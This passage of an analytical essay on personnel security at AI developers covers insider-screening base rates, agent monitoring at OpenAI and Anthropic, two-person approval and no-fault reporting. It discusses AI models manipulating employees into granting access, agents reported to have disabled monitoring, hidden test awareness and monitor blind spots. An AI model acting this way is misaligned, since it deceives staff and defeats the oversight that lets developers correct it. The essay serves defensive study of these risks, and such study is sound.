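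A laboratory would have to repeat its checks on employees, because people can change after they are checked. Robert Hanssen began spying three years after his background investigation, and Jonathan Pollard, a US Navy analyst, began five years after a routine reinvestigation, according to Band and colleagues.

### Thirty false alarms for three people

The *base rate* is the share of a population that has the condition being screened for. Suppose 3 of an AI developer's 3,000 employees are affected, a base rate of 0.1 per cent, and a yearly screen flags 90 per cent of affected employees and 1 per cent of the others. On average, the screen would flag 2.7 affected employees and about 30 unaffected ones each year, so only about 8 per cent of its flags would be correct.

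The table compares this with two changes. The company could run the same screen every month, or it could keep the yearly screen and give everyone it flags a second check. The second check correctly flags 80 per cent of the affected people it covers and wrongly flags 5 per cent of the rest. Both rows assume that the errors in each screen or check are independent of those in the others.

| Method | Affected people flagged | Others flagged | Share of flagged people who are affected |
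|---|---|---|---|
| Yearly screen | 2.7 | 30 | 8% |
| Monthly screens | 3.0 | 340 | 1% |
| Yearly screen, then second check | 2.2 | 1.5 | 59% |

Monthly screening would catch people sooner than yearly screening, but it would wrongly bring more than a tenth of the staff under suspicion within a year, because each person would be screened 12 times. Yearly screening would still be much quicker than the 32 months that the average fraud in CERT's study lasted.

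The second check reduces the false alarms from 30 to one or two, but it misses some people the screen had caught. The two stages together therefore find 72 per cent of the affected employees instead of 90.

In practice, the screen's errors tend to repeat from month to month, because the same features of a person's job cause them. An engineer who works at night and repairs broken tests will look unusual in March for the same reasons as in February. If the errors were identical every month, the screen would wrongly flag 30 people in a year instead of the 340 expected if errors were independent, but it would also miss the same affected employees each time, so repeating it would find nobody new.

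Sharing errors with the first screen only makes a second check worse. Suppose the second check relies on the same logs and therefore wrongly flags half of the innocent people the first screen flagged, instead of 5 per cent. About 15 of them would remain, and the share of correct flags would fall from 59 per cent to 13 per cent. A useful second check needs different evidence. If the screen looked at access records, somebody could ask the engineer's colleague whether the work was really urgent, or compare the stored test results with the originals.

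The biggest uncertainty is the figure of 3 affected employees, since there is no known case. If only one person were affected, about 3 per cent of the yearly screen's flags would be right. If nobody were affected, the screen would still flag 30 people, and an investigator who expected to find somebody might well think one of them looked guilty.

### How well do the tools work on real staff?

An error rate of 1 per cent may be optimistic. Much of the research on software that detects insiders uses a CERT dataset of invented emails, file records, web histories and logins from an invented organisation. *OrgForge-IT* (2026), which introduces a newer synthetic benchmark, points out that the CERT data include no examples of social engineering (manipulating people to get past security). They also lack the chat threads and code-review requests that fill a modern software company's records. A program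 could therefore do very well on this dataset without being tested on anything like Dana's case.

False alarms are a problem even in this simplified world. *A Hybrid Insider Threat Detection Framework* (2026) reports reducing them from about 80 a day to about 6 on one version of the dataset by requiring evidence from several kinds of log to fit together. That is still about 2,300 a year. Another method in the same comparison produced fewer than one false alarm every two days, but it found almost none of the insiders. The dataset is not real, although the paper describes it as real, so these results do not show how the software would perform in an actual company.

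Language models have the same difficulty. *An Ethically Grounded LLM-Based Approach to Insider Threat Synthesis and Detection* (2025) tested two models on 381 normal logs and 4 that showed an insider threat. Both models found all 4, but one also flagged slightly more than 10 per cent of the normal logs, or roughly ten false alarms for every real threat. Threats made up about 1 per cent of these logs, ten times the share of affected employees in the example above. Overall accuracy is not a useful measure here either, because a program that never flagged anything would have classified about 99 per cent of the logs correctly.

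Error rates from real workforces are scarce. Employers have little reason to publish them and seldom know how many insiders they missed. The nearest thing to field evidence is an old CERT study of banks, which found that software had helped to uncover only 6 per cent of the frauds it examined. In 2006 Band and colleagues recommended measuring how common the supposed warning signs are compared with actual insider activity. Without that measurement, nobody can tell how likely a given flag is to indicate real insider activity.

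### What AI developers have published

Developers have published more about monitoring their models than about monitoring their staff. OpenAI has monitored its internal coding agents since about October 2025. *OpenAI monitors internal coding agents for risky conduct* (Tarre, 2026) describes a system in which another model reads each session, including the agent's written reasoning, within 30 minutes of its end. The system covers more than 99.9 per cent of the traffic. In five months it read tens of millions of sessions and raised about 1,000 alerts of moderate severity, many from deliberate tests by OpenAI staff. No session outside the tests reached the highest severity level.

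About 1,000 alerts in five months is roughly seven a day, few enough for people to read. A monitor that wrongly flagged 1 per cent of the monitored sessions would have produced hundreds of thousands of false alerts. Any monitor working at this scale has to leave nearly every session unflagged, and most of the sessions in a slow entrapment look harmless. OpenAI also says it cannot yet measure with confidence how much its monitor misses in real traffic.

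By October 2026 OpenAI had added more stages. *How we detect frontier model misalignment* (OpenAI, 2026) lists probes that read a model's internal activity, a second model that reviews its work, an agent that investigates, a further automated investigation, and finally a human response. The probes and the reviewing model should make somewhat different mistakes, since one uses internal activity and the other uses text. The investigating agent might also be able to follow one working relationship across many sessions, if OpenAI let it. Monitors can also be targets. Rao (2026), in *OpenAI agents disabled internal misbehavior monitoring system*, reported that agents had switched off parts of OpenAI's monitoring system.

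Anthropic first scanned about 141,000 transcripts and found the three break-ins that it disclosed in July. It later discovered that this scan had left out a set of transcripts, which contained a fourth. Anthropic's *An alignment assessment of recent cybersecurity incidents* (2026) describes the wider search that followed, of roughly 481 million transcripts. A simple first stage flagged 9.2 million of them, just under 2 per cent, for signs of internet access, and Claude then reviewed those. The search found the same four incidents and no others as serious.

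In this real case, a second check reduced an unmanageable number of flags to a manageable one. The case is less informative about what the search missed, because Anthropic already knew what the four incidents looked like. The original scan missed the fourth incident because nobody had included the right transcripts, so a better detector would not have found it.

These searches also targeted behaviour other than influence on staff. Anthropic's *Investigating unintended model actions in our evaluations and internal use* (2026) sorts the behaviour it found into four categories, such as exploiting a software flaw and working around a restriction on data. All four concern what Claude did to software and websites. If an agent persuades an engineer to grant it access, it no longer needs to work around a restriction, and a monitor built to catch workarounds may record only that the agent used a permission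 it was given.

According to AISI's *Technical primer* (2026), many techniques for monitoring AI systems are new, and their effectiveness and limits are poorly understood.

### What monitoring can cost

Anyone who reads an engineer's conversations with a model for signs of manipulation also learns what the engineer has revealed about herself and her colleagues. OpenAI limits this intrusion by showing human reviewers only the sessions its monitor flags. The rule is sensible, but employees may still feel watched, and some would probably move their more candid questions to a personal account, where the company has no record of them.

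Monitoring can make people more or less willing to come forward. In the earlier example, an engineer four steps into an entrapment was better off reporting only if she put the chance of discovery above 50 per cent. Visible monitoring that raised her estimate from 30 to 60 per cent would make reporting the better choice, as long as the company treated people who confessed much better than people who were caught. But a colleague who has done nothing wrong may keep quiet about an odd request if reporting it means security staff will go through months of her conversations.

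Losing such reports would also make the monitor harder to check. Part of OpenAI's evidence for its monitor is that it flagged every incident employees had reported separately. If employees stopped reporting, the company would lose one of its few ways to find out what the monitor misses, and it could easily take the lack of reports as a sign that nothing was wrong.

Employees with honest concerns about AI are especially likely to be wrongly suspected. One who thinks that models may have feelings might object to a test, talk to a model at length about its situation, or ask for a restriction to be lifted. Another might criticise a monitor because it gives false reassurance. Both could look like a sincere advocate whom a misaligned system has won over. Suppose 150 of the 3,000 employees hold such views openly. Even if all 3 affected employees were among them, which is unlikely, 147 of the 150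 would be innocent. A compromised employee also has good reason to avoid attention, so outspokenness is a poor sign of compromise.

Treating opinions as warning signs would silence some of the people most likely to notice a real problem. It could also create a grievance where there was none, as the case of the dismissed information officer in Shaw and Sellers' account shows. A company can avoid much of this by investigating what someone did to a safeguard rather than their opinion of it.

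The law also limits monitoring, and the limits vary by country. In 2017 the European Court of Human Rights ruled in favour of Bogdan Bărbulescu, a Romanian engineer whose employer had dismissed him after monitoring his messages at work. The court objected, among other things, that Romanian judges had not properly examined whether the employer had warned him in advance about the extent of the monitoring. In Germany, works councils, which represent employees, have a say before an employer introduces technology that can monitor staff behaviour. American employers generally have more freedom, but federal labour law restricts surveillance of employees who organise over their working conditions, and New York State requires employers to give written notice of electronic monitoring. A developer with offices in several places would need legal advice before it began monitoring, and would probably have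 to tell staff what it was doing.

### The model or the employee?

In *Misaligned AI as a New Insider Risk*, Pistillo and colleagues recommend applying to AI models the kind of continuous checks that governments already use on people with security clearances. They propose testing a model in the setting where it will work, monitoring it throughout its time there, and setting clear rules for withdrawing its access. They are mainly concerned with harm the model does itself, but the approach also suits a model that acts as a handler.

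Its main advantage is that one model talks to many employees, so all of their conversations provide evidence about the same model. Suppose, again with invented numbers, that staff have 20,000 conversations a day with a model, and it makes an improper request in two of them. A weak monitor catches a tenth of those requests and wrongly flags one innocent conversation in 10,000. Over 30 days it would flag about 6 of the 60 improper requests and about 60 innocent conversations.

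Only 9 per cent of those flags would be correct, about the same as in the yearly screen of staff. But the company needs to recognise only one or two of the six correct flags to learn that its model makes such requests, and it can then search the rest of the record for more. Reviewing the 60 false flags would take some time, but nobody would have to treat an employee as a suspect.

The advantage shrinks if the model concentrates on one person. At one improper request a week, the same monitor would have only about a one in three chance of catching any of these requests in a month. If the monitor consistently misses this kind of request, more conversations will not help.

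Developers can also examine a model's internal activity. *Natural Language Autoencoders Produce Unsupervised Explanations of LLM Activations* (Fraser-Taliente, Kantamneni et al., 2026) describes a tool that translates this activity into ordinary text. One part of the tool writes a description of the activity, and another tries to reconstruct the activity from the description alone. The researchers train both parts to make the reconstruction accurate, so the description has to carry some information about the activity, but the training does not directly reward it for being true. When Anthropic examined Claude Opus 4.6 before release, the tool revealed cases in which the model believed it was being tested but did not say so.

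A tool like this might one day show why an agent had asked Dana to renew its permission, which the transcript alone could not show. Lindsey (2026), in *Interpretability team priorities update*, explains that Anthropic is putting more effort into such methods partly because newer models can do more of their thinking without writing it down, which makes it more urgent to improve, evaluate and deploy the methods. Until these methods are better tested, an investigator should treat their output as a lead to check against other records, and a company should not make them its main defence.

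Watching only the model would still miss part of the sequence. Neither Dana's decision to leave the renewal off the monthly list nor her silence in May appeared in any conversation. The company could have caught the missing entry by comparing active permissions with the list of exceptions. This check applies to everyone and doesn't require a theory about who is vulnerable. It would also catch ordinary mistakes and people recruited by an outside party, so it would be worth doing even if no AI system ever entrapped anyone.

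It is therefore better to monitor the model and the safeguards continuously, and to examine an individual employee's conduct only when that monitoring turns up a specific reason to do so. Some affected employees would go unnoticed for longer than if the laboratory screened all its staff. But screening everyone would put about 30 innocent people under suspicion each year to find fewer than three affected employees, and it would make their colleagues warier of reporting strange requests, even though such a report could stop an entrapment early.

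## What should personnel security at AI developers do?

Personnel security is the vetting, rules, support and follow-up an organisation uses to manage the risk from people it trusts. At an AI developer, it should stop anyone from weakening a safeguard alone and make it easy for them to speak up early. Anthropic's published policies do more about the first goal than the second.

### What developers promise about insiders

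In October 2024 Anthropic outlined non-binding plans for securing more dangerous models. Nobody would keep permanent, powerful access to model weights. Employees who needed access would have to give a reason, use a hardware authentication device and get approval for temporary permission. The company also planned an insider-threat programme that would encourage staff to report risks, and exercises that simulated an attack by an insider.

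Anthropic narrowed its binding security commitment in May 2025. Until then, its ASL-3 standard had excluded only "highly sophisticated state-compromised insiders" from the threats it had to withstand. The amendment excluded all sophisticated insiders and all state-compromised insiders. Anthropic's *Activating AI Safety Level 3 Protections* (2025) describes the standard's first use, with Claude Opus 4, in the same month. Anthropic may still work on the excluded threats, but the standard would not cover an engineer with lasting access to the weights whom a model had compromised.

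Anthropic's current *Responsible Scaling Policy* (2026) is more ambitious. The company plans to keep central logs of all critical AI development and use AI to search them for concerning behaviour by human and AI insiders, a state it calls "eyes on everything". The policy also recommends that the whole industry adopt controls strong enough to restrain even a company's chief executive and most privileged engineers, though Anthropic does not promise to do so unilaterally.

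The policy measures security partly against a scale from RAND, an American research organisation. RAND's *Securing AI Model Weights* (2024) listed 38 ways to attack a developer and defined five levels of protection. The third should stop criminal gangs and insiders, and the fourth should stop most operations by the leading state hackers. Anthropic recommends roughly the fourth for the most capable models, and Google DeepMind also uses RAND's levels in its Frontier Safety Framework. However, the scale concerns the theft of weights, so a company could reach the fourth level and still be vulnerable to an engineer who approves a harmful change to a monitor, although some of the same controls would help.

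### When the insider is a model

*How Personnel Security can Inform the New World of AI Insider Risk* (Martin and Mercer, 2025) divides protective measures into three groups and adapts each to AI systems. Pre-trust measures come before access is granted, and include testing a model much as an employer would vet a job applicant. In-trust measures come afterwards and include monitoring and confidential channels for reporting concerns. Foundations, such as governance and culture, support both. Martin and Mercer also suggest that a body like AISI could keep the equivalent of criminal records for AI systems, and that companies could use models from different vendors to check each other. They acknowledge that the evidence on insider risk is weak for humans as well as for AI.

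Pistillo and colleagues note that most American insider-risk rules define an insider as a person, so programmes built on them may not cover AI models at all. They want the US government to set clear rules for withdrawing a model's access and to set out in advance how to contain and review a model that breaks the rules.

Both proposals deal mainly with a model that misuses its own access. Martin and Mercer also mention a model that persuades a manager to widen its permissions by claiming that it cannot do its job otherwise. The permission is then genuine and recorded as the manager's decision. Even if the company later withdraws the model's access, the manager still has that decision to explain and may still want to hide it.

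A developer therefore has to deal with the person as well as the model. It should treat a model's improper request to an employee as a safety incident even if the employee refused. When it finds such a request, it should also recheck what other employees approved on the same model's advice, because those who helped unwittingly will not know they have anything to report. An employee who wants to raise a concern about a model needs a way to do so that does not involve that model. If the security team uses an AI system to sort incoming reports, a person should read reports about models first.

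### A second signature

Two-person approval makes it harder for an AI system to weaken a safeguard through one employee. It should cover actions such as switching off a monitor, widening an agent's permissions, editing stored test results, and granting or renewing an exception. Dana's employer had such a rule, but the software did not enforce it. If it had, she would have had to wake a colleague or wait until morning.

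The practice is well established in defence. The American military requires two authorised people to be present whenever anyone has access to a nuclear weapon, and each must be able to recognise an incorrect or unauthorised act. For businesses, Silowash and colleagues recommend dividing sensitive duties between employees. No controlled trial shows how much harm either practice has prevented. In one of CERT's cases, the check failed because the car salesman's scheme at the credit-reporting company grew to include two employees who could override it.

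When a change needs two people's agreement, a handler has to win over both. If one employee in 100 would go along with a harmful change, two employees chosen at random would both do so one time in 10,000. Real pairs are riskier, because colleagues influence each other and often face the same deadline. The company should choose the second person, preferably from outside the project.

Two honest people can also fail together if both rely on the same AI system. Suppose each reviewer, working alone, would miss one misleading change in ten. Two independent reviewers would both miss only one in 100. But if both read and believe the same AI-written summary, the pair still misses nearly one in ten. Anthropic recognises a broader version of this problem in its policy. Once models do much of the analysis behind a risk assessment, the company wants assessors to consider that AI systems may have manipulated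 key evidence.

The second reviewer should therefore see the change itself, without the summary that the first reviewer read, and write a sentence saying what the safeguard will no longer do. A reviewer who has to ask the model in order to write that sentence should not sign off on the change. The military requirement that each person be able to recognise an unauthorised act serves the same purpose.

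The rule takes a modest amount of staff time if it covers only safeguards. If a company made 200 changes to safeguards a week and each took a second reviewer 15 minutes, the reviews would take 50 hours a week, a little more than one full-time job. Reviewing every code change this carefully would take far more time now that agents write most of the code, and overloaded reviewers would probably start signing off on changes without reading them.

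### Reporting an odd request

Developers could also require employees to report unusual requests from a model, much as American defence personnel must report suspicious foreign contacts. A single report could be enough to start a search of the model's other conversations.

The rule on what staff should report has to be specific. Conrad's co-workers failed to report him partly because petty illegality seemed normal to them, and an engineer who uses agents all day will be used to odd behaviour. A useful list of what to report might include any suggestion from a model that she approve an action after the fact, keep something from a colleague, let the model use her credentials, or weaken a check on the model itself. She should be able to report it with one click that attaches the conversation, and the security team should tell her what it found.

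Most reports would turn out to be harmless, since agents often have good reasons to ask for more access. If 1 per cent of 3,000 employees filed a report each week, the security team would have 30 to read, which is manageable. Treating the people who report as suspects would do more harm than the extra reading. The team should respond to a report about a model by searching the model's conversations, and should search the employee's only if there is a specific sign of wrongdoing.

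No one has reliably measured how much espionage the foreign-contact rules prevent. Schultz's case shows that a reporting deadline does little to help someone who has already missed it.

### A way back

The psychiatrist David Charney worked with the defence teams of three American spies and came to believe that some spies would stop if they had a safe way to do so. *The Psychology of Espionage* (Charney and Irvin, 2016) describes ten stages in a spy's life. Spying at first relieves a sense of personal failure, but the spy later feels regretful, lonely and trapped. Charney thinks that at certain stages a spy might come forward if offered the right incentives.

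Charney and Irvin also describe Project Slammer, an American government study that began with interviews of 30 imprisoned spies. Its researchers concluded that the excitement of spying faded and the stress grew, but spies were reluctant to get out because they risked severe punishment. This is more direct evidence of entrapment than the espionage and CERT databases provide, because the researchers asked the insiders themselves. It is still weak evidence, because prisoners have reasons to describe themselves as trapped, and the same study concluded that spies showed no remorse until after their arrest. Fear of punishment may have kept many of them from confessing, but it is unclear how many wanted to stop.

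Charney's *NOIR White Paper* proposes a National Office of Intelligence Reconciliation (NOIR), where spies could turn themselves in. The office would be small, inexpensive, publicly known and independent of the intelligence agencies. According to American Thinker's *New Deal for Insider Spies Could Have Prevented Snowden Case* (2014), spies who came forward would face penalties other than prison, because Charney considers learning what damage they did far more important than punishing them. NOIR4USA's *Benefits of the NOIR Concept*, from the proposal's own website, adds that their agreement would require them to cooperate fully in assessing that damage. The United States does not appear to have created such an office, so nobody knows whether spies would use it.

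An AI developer could try the idea more easily than a government could, because most of what an entrapped employee had done would breach company rules, and the company can decide how to punish that. In the earlier calculation, a cap on what the employee could lose by disclosing made honesty the better choice for her even after four steps. Anthropic's scaling policy protects staff from retaliation when they report violations, but it does not specify what happens to someone who reports her own.

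Under no-fault reporting, people who report their own mistakes or breaches early and honestly face limited or no punishment. Aviation offers a tested model. Since the 1970s, American pilots have been able to report safety problems confidentially to NASA, which cannot punish them. A pilot who reports an unintentional violation within ten days can usually avoid a penalty from the aviation regulator. The protection does not cover crimes, accidents or deliberate violations.

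An AI developer would need to go somewhat further, because an entrapped employee's later breaches are deliberate. Its terms might look like this:

| What the employee reports | When | Possible response |
|---|---|---|
| A skipped approval or shared credential | Within a few days | No punishment, and help with repairing the safeguard |
| Several breaches that she concealed | Before anyone asks | She keeps her job but may lose some access |
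| The same breaches | After an investigation has begun | Ordinary discipline, with credit for cooperating |
| A breach for money, or one intended to cause harm | At any time | No protection, but credit for information that limits the harm |

A no-fault rule for employees who report their own breaches would probably make some people readier to break rules, but it could still reduce the number of breaches that go unreported. Suppose that 20 employees a year breach a safeguard and only a fifth report it, leaving 16 breaches unreported. If the rule raised the number of breaches to 25 but led 60 per cent of those employees to report, only ten would go unreported. These numbers are invented, and the rule would do harm if it encouraged many more breaches without many more reports. A company could limit abuse by withdrawing the protection once an investigation begins and reducing it for people who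 use it repeatedly.

A model could also tell an employee that a small breach is safe because she can always report it later. If she does report it, the attempt fails and the company learns about the model. The danger is that she puts it off, which is a good reason to give full protection only to employees who report within a few days and less protection to those who report later.

The company cannot promise that prosecutors will take the same view. It should say so plainly and pay for the employee to speak to an independent lawyer before she decides.

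### Vetting, leave and training

Vetting before hiring can do little about gradual entrapment. Most known human insiders turned only after joining, according to Martin and Mercer. Charney and Irvin add that tests for risky traits inevitably reject some harmless people and pass some who later spy. An engineer may also have no contact with the company's unreleased models until she is hired. Vetting is still useful against people planted by a rival or foreign state, but a developer should put more effort into safeguards after hiring. It could, for example, remove old permissions whenever someone changes roles, since employees tend to accumulate access they no longer need.

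Banks use compulsory leave to uncover fraud. American regulators have long recommended that staff in sensitive jobs take two consecutive weeks off each year, because many frauds need daily attention and a replacement may notice them. The accountant who paid a fictitious employee for six years had sole responsibility for her client's accounts, so nobody else was in a position to notice.

Somebody covering for Dana in late April might have asked why an agent could edit test results. But a replacement who asked the agent to explain the job would get the agent's account of it, so the handover should be based on the list of active permissions and exceptions instead. Under permanent rotation, people who are new to a system may also depend on the AI more than the experts they replaced. Regular leave for the few people who look after safeguards is therefore probably better than moving engineers around.

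Training is inexpensive, though there is little evidence that it works. It could describe the sequence from the AI system's useful help to the employee's silence, so that staff recognise it while it is still easy to leave. Milgram's experiments suggest that knowing the pattern may not be enough, so employees should also practise refusing a request and filing a report.

### Does treating people well help?

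CERT has also studied whether treating staff better could reduce insider harm. For *The Critical Role of Positive Incentives for Reducing Insider Threats* (2016), Moore, Perl and colleagues first examined three cases of disgruntled insiders. All three insiders seemed to feel unsupported by their employer, but only two seemed disengaged from their work. The team then surveyed 23 people who worked on insider threats, each at a different organisation. Respondents who thought their colleagues felt well supported tended to report less deliberate misbehaviour.

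The result may reflect the respondents more than their employers. Each estimated both the support and the misbehaviour, so someone who liked the organisation could easily have rated it favourably on both. Moore and colleagues acknowledge that they cannot generalise from the survey or show that support causes better behaviour. They also studied disgruntled employees, whereas an entrapped engineer might be happy at work until she discovers what she has done.

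*Reducing Insider Risk Through Positive Deterrence*, a later article that draws on this work, makes stronger claims than the survey justifies, but its practical advice is sensible. It recommends pairing penalties with a confidential way to complain about them, and requiring investigators to look for evidence both for and against their suspicions. These measures cost little and could make an employee less afraid that a report would end in unfair treatment. Nobody has tested whether they would lead an entrapped employee to come forward.

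### Outsiders with a desk inside

In October 2026 METR, a nonprofit that evaluates advanced AI models, began placing staff inside Anthropic. Anthropic's *An update on independent evaluators* (2026) announced the arrangement, which gives six people company laptops, office space and roughly the same internal tools as Anthropic's own risk assessors. METR will publish its findings about risks, incidents and practices, and Anthropic cannot veto them. Anthropic can require redactions only in narrow categories set in advance, such as customer data and model architecture, and METR may say publicly whether it thinks a redaction is justified.

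METR had tried a lighter version earlier in the year with Anthropic, Google, Meta and OpenAI. Its *Frontier Risk Report (February to March 2026)* (2026) stated that, except where noted, no redaction had removed anything important to its conclusions. Such a statement lets readers judge how much weight to give a report they cannot see in full.

More such arrangements may follow. Anthropic has also signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence, in which companies pledged to work with independent external auditors or evaluators.

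Embedded assessors could help counter gradual entrapment by comparing active permissions with the list of exceptions and asking employees to explain safeguards without an AI system's help. They could also receive reports from staff who do not trust their managers. This would be closer to Charney's independent office than anything inside the company, but the assessors would first need agreed rules on confidentiality and on what they must report.

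Before Anthropic announced the terms, SE Gyges (2026) argued in *Is METR A Meaningful Check On Anthropic?* that METR is too small, too close to the company and dependent on access that Anthropic could revoke. METR has disclosed that some of its staff have strong social ties to employees of AI companies. The right to publish answers part of this criticism, because METR could tell the public about a problem that Anthropic refused to fix, but it does not let METR stop a model's deployment.

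Conflict-of-interest rules offer only limited protection. Outside reviewers of Anthropic's risk reports cannot have financial interests in the company or be relatives, partners or housemates of its employees, but the rules do not mention friends. Payment is another problem. Stanciuc (2026), in *Anthropic is funding its own independent evaluator*, reports that Anthropic pays the consulting firm Accenture to embed evaluators, while conceding that pooled or government funding would be better.

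A model could also influence the assessors, because they use the company's tools and work among its employees. If the six assessors each read 50 transcripts every working day, they would get through 1,500 a week, or 1.5 per cent of the roughly 100,000 that Anthropic's monitors flag. They will probably need AI to search the rest, and should use another developer's model where they can. They should also check a random sample of the original records themselves, and rotate, as bank examiners often do, so that no one stays long enough to lose their independence.

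### Protecting whistleblowers

The company should handle no-fault reports, in which employees confess their own wrongdoing, separately from cases where an employee tells a regulator or the public that the company is hiding a danger. Anthropic lets staff report violations of its scaling policy anonymously and choose who receives the report. If the complaint concerns the executive responsible for the policy, at least one recipient must sit on the board. Anthropic also promises not to use non-disparagement agreements to stop current or former employees from raising safety concerns. Since January 2026, California's SB 53 has protected certain employees of AI developers who report catastrophic risks to the authorities.

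Carelessly written rules against entrapment could undermine these protections. A duty to report odd requests from a model should not force an employee to reveal that she is preparing a complaint. Investigators should not search an employee's conversations with a model just because she has criticised a safeguard.

The hardest case is a whistleblower whom a model has helped, as the simulated assistant helped Jenny. The whistleblower's concern may still be true, so investigators should first check it against the records and look into the model's role separately. Otherwise a company could dismiss any inconvenient complaint by arguing that an AI system had manipulated the person who made it. Someone outside the management chain should decide whether manipulation occurred, because managers named in a complaint have a reason to believe it did.
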